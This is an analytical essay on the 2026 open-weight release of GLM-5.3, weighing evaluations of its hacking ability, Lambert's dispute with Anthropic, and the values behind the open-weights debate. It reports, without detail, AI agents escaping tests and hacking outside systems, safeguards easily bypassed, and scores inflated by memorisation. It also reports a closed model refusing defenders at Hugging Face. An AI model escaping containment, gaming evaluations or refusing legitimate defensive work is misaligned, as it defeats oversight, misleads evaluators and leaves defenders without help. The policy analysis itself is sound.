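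Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August under a permissive licence. The model has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is much easier to run. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the launch lent credibility to both sides of the argument over whether such models are too dangerous to release. That seems right, since critics could point out that the developer itself had acknowledged the danger, and supporters could answer that it had taken precautions and published anyway.

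CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights became public, and found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The result could help defenders prepare, but it came too late to affect the release.

Anthropic's report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), followed on 29 September. It compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April to selected defenders. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. If both models had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, and a gap of six successes could easily be chance. An open-weight model had therefore roughly caught up with Mythos Preview on this task in under five months. AISI had declined to predict this, although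 it fits the lag AISI had measured.

Fasano and colleagues also found that people could easily get around GLM-5.3's safeguards. They concluded that its release significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious actors, and acknowledged that the same abilities could help defenders.

Other testers broadly support the finding about capability. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen realistic attack scenarios on simulated networks. The model completed three of them at least once, which was Irregular's strongest result for any open-weight model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). It still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its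 predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

These results don't conflict, but they support different conclusions because the testers used different baselines. GLM-5.3 was much more capable than the open-weight model before it and slightly less capable than a closed model from April. Anthropic's comparison with its own safeguarded models suggests that attackers gained a lot. The gain would have looked much smaller if Anthropic had compared GLM-5.3 with what a well-equipped government could already do.

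### Lambert's reply

In a post on 6 October called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, Lambert answered the warnings. He did not dispute the capability results, and he accepted that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem so alarming. But he argued that little had visibly changed in the month since GLM-5.3's release. He also wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but that this would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk" (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

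This is a good challenge because Lambert treated the warnings as a prediction that could turn out false. If people say that a capability will cripple essential systems once criminals have it, and criminals then get it, what happens in the following months is evidence for or against the prediction.

A month without reports of an attack using the model is weak evidence, though, if nobody could have traced an attack to it. Suppose there was a 50% chance that the weights had already led to a serious attack. If the public would have learned of the model's role in only 20% of such cases by early October, the lack of reports lowers the chance to about 44%. If the public would have learned of it in 90% of cases, the chance falls to about 9%. Attackers who run a model on their own machines leave no records with its developer, so the share of cases the public would have learned about in such a short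 period is probably closer to 20% than to 90%.

Lambert's claim about April has another weakness. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. They had been working for months by the time GLM-5.3 came out. An uneventful September might mean that a release in April would have been harmless, or it might mean that the head start worked. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many of the flaws the software's owners had fixed. In *a year to fix security*, the developer who writes as jyn argues that AI can find and repair flaws quickly, but that people still have to install the repairs, which jyn considers the hard part.

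### What happened next

In the weeks after Lambert's post, so many serious flaws in widely used software became public that people began to speak of "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous. He conceded that he should have said more precisely what he meant by "fine", and that some of the people he had criticised had described the coming instability reasonably. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software.

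A wave of disclosures is hard to interpret because the number would rise even if defenders were doing well. Each disclosure means that somebody found a flaw, and often that somebody is fixing it. Lambert also pointed out that many steps separate a flaw from harm. The research organisation Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build an attack on the Firefox browser, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

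Evidence about actual attacks was more limited. Lambert noted a rise in reported hacks and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but he thought the crypto industry was a poor indicator of new harm because it has a long history of hacks. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working.

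The uptick followed the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, as critics of the release would expect, though the timing alone doesn't establish that the model caused it. Supporters can reply, as Lambert did, that the disruption had so far been confined to those running large digital products. Some of the attackers may have used closed models. If so, an analyst who assumes that providers stop all such misuse would attribute too much of any rise to open weights.

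AISI noted in July that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences. The number of organisations that did so would also affect how many of the new flaws led to harm.

### Defenders whom closed models refused

Defenders also had an argument for open weights. When Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, was attacked in July 2026, it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to respond after a commercial closed model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The attacker seems to have been a closed system too. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes how agents from OpenAI and other companies escaped from tests that summer and hacked into outside systems, and Hugging Face was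 apparently one of the targets.

Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, takes the case as evidence that closed models are not inherently safer. One incident can't establish how often defenders or attackers run into refusals. But it does show that safeguards can hinder defenders, a harm that an estimate of misuse leaves out.

A closed model's refusals of defenders also affect what open release adds. Suppose 100 attackers and 1,000 defenders ask a closed model for help, and it refuses 90 of the attackers and 300 of the defenders. Publishing equivalent weights could then help up to 90 more attackers and 300 more defenders. If the provider learns to recognise defenders and refuses only 30 of them, the benefit of publishing falls by nine tenths and the added risk stays the same. Closed developers can therefore weaken the case for open weights by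 refusing fewer defenders.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that privately run models remove obstacles for attackers, who could manage teams of hacking agents without a provider watching. He also objects that Anthropic denied most defenders access to Mythos. These views are consistent, but they don't place him clearly on either side of the dispute over open weights.

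### Estimates and value choices

The table sorts the main claims about these models. Evidence could confirm or refute the estimates in the middle column. The choices in the right column are often implicit, and people can disagree about them even when they accept every estimate.

| Party | Estimates | Value choices |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.3 is good enough at hacking to need extra checks. | About two weeks of checks is enough before an irreversible release. |
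| AISI | Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. | The benefits of openness have to be balanced against security. |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview, and attackers gain significantly. | Safeguarded closed models are the right comparison, and a gain of this size is a serious concern. |
| Lambert | Incidents will increase, without a sudden jump in risk. | Costly turbulence can count as "fine", and people who predict disaster should have to show it. |
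| Saxe | Private use removes obstacles for attackers. | Defenders' access matters as much as attackers' access. |

Some claims combine an estimate with a value judgment. When Fasano and colleagues write that attackers gain "significantly", they are estimating the gain and also judging how large a gain deserves concern. Lambert's "fine" combines the two as well. Both claims could be true if attacks rose by 30%, even though they seem to contradict each other, because Lambert expects an increase and Anthropic doesn't say how large an increase it means.

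### Who stands to gain

Companies on both sides have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and cheap open-weight models threaten that business. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, relays a claim made to Axios by a source "close to the Trump administration" that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The claim comes from one anonymous source and may overstate how organised the lobbying is.

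Z.AI profits from attention to its models. Its shares rose more than 2,000% between their listing in January and late June 2026, according to KrASIA. Announcing that a model is almost too dangerous to publish also advertises it. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that people would run them on.

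These interests are a reason to look for independent tests, and some exist. CAISI, Irregular and Japan's institute all found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open-weight model, so Anthropic's motives do little to discredit that finding. jyn likewise says that Anthropic has a financial reason to warn people off open models but is right this time. The motives matter more for choices that outsiders can't check by repeating a test, such as which baseline a company prefers and when it calls an increase significant.

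### What better data could close

The largest factual gap is how many attacks use open-weight models rather than closed models or older tools. Investigators could record which model an attacker used whenever they seize a server or recover its logs, and companies that host open-weight models could report the abuse they detect. Even a rough breakdown of recent attacks would improve on what anyone knows now, though it would be incomplete because the most careful attackers leave the least evidence.

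Better tests would also help. Pogorelec reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined in a separate exercise, in which GLM-5.3 looked for flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source code. The model already knew what much of the code should look like, so high scores on familiar code may overstate how well a model finds flaws in software it has never seen. The agreement about GLM-5.3's capability may therefore rest partly on inflated scores, which testers could check with newly written code. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem may distort absolute scores more than the gap between open and closed models.

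Nobody has good figures on how often closed services refuse requests from real defenders or how quickly companies repair the flaws that AI finds, though both can be measured.

Suppose researchers closed all of these gaps and found, hypothetically, that over a year attackers using GLM-5.3 caused $60 million in losses and defenders using it prevented $70 million. A supporter could call the release a success because the losses prevented exceeded the losses caused by $10 million. A critic could reply that the losses fell on clinics while the savings went to software companies. Another analyst might exclude whatever people could have done with Kimi K3.1 Pro once Moonshot published its weights in November. That analyst would count only GLM-5.3's first ten weeks, or about a fifth of both figures if people used it evenly through the year.

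A critic could also accept that the release turned out well and still think Z.AI should not have made it. On this view, a developer has to justify an irreversible step with what it knows at the time, and a good result after two weeks of checks may just be luck. This is a disagreement about the burden of proof, so counting attacks afterward cannot resolve it.

The choice of attacker would also still matter. mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, suggests that Mythos is much more dangerous than GLM-5.2 in the hands of an amateur, but that its advantage shrinks for a state with hundreds of skilled hackers. Researchers could test this, but they could not determine whether a government should worry more about amateurs or rival states, because that depends partly on what it most wants to protect.

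Some people support open weights for reasons that data about attacks would hardly affect. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates*. Others think controlling the weights is hopeless. In a June column for Lawfare, Tom Uren called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to strengthen their defences. AISI also expects capabilities to spread, but it values the months before they do, which defenders can use to prepare. Even if evidence settled how many months a restriction would gain, deciding how much burden on researchers and businesses those months would justify would still require a value judgment.

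### More precise, or only more technical?

A sceptic could fairly argue that the marginal-risk approach gave people technical terms for views they already held. In April, Lambert thought fears about open weights were exaggerated, and he mostly still thought so after six months of new evidence. Anthropic warned in April that the spread of Mythos-level abilities could have severe consequences, and in September it warned that those abilities had spread. Neither changed their conclusion. The published figures are success rates and time lags, and nobody has converted them into a change in the chance of harm.

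The vague predictions also support the sceptic. In his October review, Lambert quoted the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic, which had said that the fallout "could be severe". A month without a catastrophe counts against Wiblin's prediction but hardly against Anthropic's. Lambert's own prediction of "fine" was just as vague until he explained it.

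But several concessions count against the sceptic's view, because people who were only justifying fixed opinions would have had little reason to make them. In 2024 people argued about whether open-weight models helped with hacking at all. Two years later, a leading open-weight developer withheld its weights because of that danger, a leading closed developer acknowledged that the same abilities help defenders, and the best-known critic of the alarm accepted that GLM-5.3 was capable and that attacks had increased. Lambert also publicly revised part of his argument when events made him less sure of it.

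Not all of this can be credited to the method. AISI and CAISI could have measured the lag without any theory of marginal risk, and Z.AI might have delayed the weights because Anthropic had restricted Mythos first. The method probably contributed by making comparison the normal way to argue, so people now respond to a frightening demonstration by asking what attackers could already do.

By the test at the start of this section, the shared figures settled much of the disagreement about capability and shifted most of the disagreement about release to other questions. Some of the remaining disagreement is still factual, because nobody knows how many attacks to attribute to open weights. Kapoor and colleagues expected roughly this outcome in 2024, when they wrote that some of the philosophical tensions over open models may never be resolved.

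Anthropic and Lambert could have come closer to resolving their dispute over GLM-5.3 if, before the weights came out, Anthropic had said how large a rise in successful attacks over six months it would consider severe, and Lambert had said how large a rise he would still call fine. If the two limits had been the same, a count of attacks might have settled the disagreement. Otherwise, readers would have known in August that the two disagreed about how much harm to tolerate.
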